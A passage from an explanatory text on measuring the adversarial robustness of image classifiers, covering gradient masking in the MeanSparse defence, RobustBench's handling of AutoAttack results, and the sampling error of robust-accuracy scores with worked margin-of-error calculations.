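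Every attack in the minimum-norm ensembles relies on the network's gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes Square, which does not. The ensembles are therefore not a safe replacement for AutoAttack on a defence that might mask gradients.

AutoAttack can also fail under ℓ∞ when a defence changes how gradients pass through the network. MeanSparse, which is on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, is a clear example. It takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that removes small deviations of internal values from their mean. Wherever the operation removes a deviation, its output is constant, so no gradient passes through it.

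The original network scored 42.67% under AutoAttack, and adding MeanSparse appeared to raise this to 44.78%. An Auto-PGD attack that used BPDA to replace the missing gradient reduced the score to 42.25%, 0.4 points below the original network. On the ImageNet leaderboard, two MeanSparse networks also score slightly lower than the plain Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L from *A Comprehensive Study*.

Because of cases like this, RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure and accepts lower results from outside evaluators. This also guards against designers who adapt their defences to AutoAttack, whose settings everyone knows in advance. Most published corrections are much smaller. On the original CIFAR-100 network, a newer attack called MALT lowered the score from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

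Wang reports a more recent gain that is difficult to check. On ImageNet, the defence appeared to raise the robust accuracy of Xu's Swin-L from 58.3% to 60.6%. It replaces a trained network's final layer with one that compares an image's internal features with a typical example of each class. These examples depend partly on the network's predictions for the whole batch of images.

A small change to one image can cause a sudden jump in these examples, so ordinary gradient attacks work poorly. Wang therefore attacked two smoother substitutes and tested the resulting images on the real defence, then attacked the defence directly with Square. This tests the defence much better than AutoAttack alone. However, only the original network faced direct gradient attacks, so part of the modified network's 2.3-point gain could come from a weaker attack.

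### Sampling error

All these scores also depend on which images the evaluator happened to choose. If a network has robust accuracy p on a very large set of images, a random sample of n images gives a result with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a robust accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±3.1 percentage points with 1,000 test images, ±1.4 with 5,000 and ±0.4 with 50,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many images.

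The Swin-L from *A Comprehensive Study* scored 62.3% under AutoAttack on the 1,000 images that Reznik and colleagues used and 59.56% on the 5,000 images of *RobustBench*. Chance could explain this 2.7-point difference, since samples of these sizes can differ by up to 3.3 points by chance. The ConvNeXt-L also scored higher on the smaller set (60.1% compared with 58.48%), and so did both networks without an attack, so that set was probably a little easier than average.

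One difference of this kind looks too large to be chance. The network that Scionis and colleagues call I1 scored 45.2% on their 1,000 images, while the leaderboard gives 40.60% for what appears to be the same network. The 4.6-point gap is larger than the sampling margin, so the two tests may have prepared or chosen their images differently.

Comparisons are more precise when both networks face the same images, because an easy sample raises both scores. Only the images that exactly one network gets right affect the difference between them. Suppose that b images survive only on network A and c images survive only on network B. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its 95% margin is about

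1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For example, suppose network A scores 60% and network B scores 58%. If they are tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, the margin of error for the difference is 4.3 points, so the evaluator cannot tell which network is better. Suppose instead that both are tested on the same 1,000 images and their results differ on only 80, with A alone correct on 50 and B alone correct on 30. The margin then falls to 1.7 points, and A's two-point lead is just outside it. If their results differed on 200 images, split 110 to 90, the margin would be 2.8 points and the lead would again be unclear.

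The same calculation can compare two attacks on one network. On Swin-L, 16 fewer images withstood AutoAttack than PGD. If PGD broke no image that AutoAttack missed, the difference is 1.6 points with a margin of 0.8. The difference exceeds that margin, even though it is about half the 3.1-point margin on a single score from 1,000 images.

The published leaderboard gives no good reason to consider either of the top two networks more robust than the other. The first leads the second by six images out of 5,000, which would fall outside the 95% margin only if their results differed on fewer than ten images. The leaderboard gives only total scores, so readers can't count the images on which the two differ, but networks with different training almost certainly differ on many more than ten.
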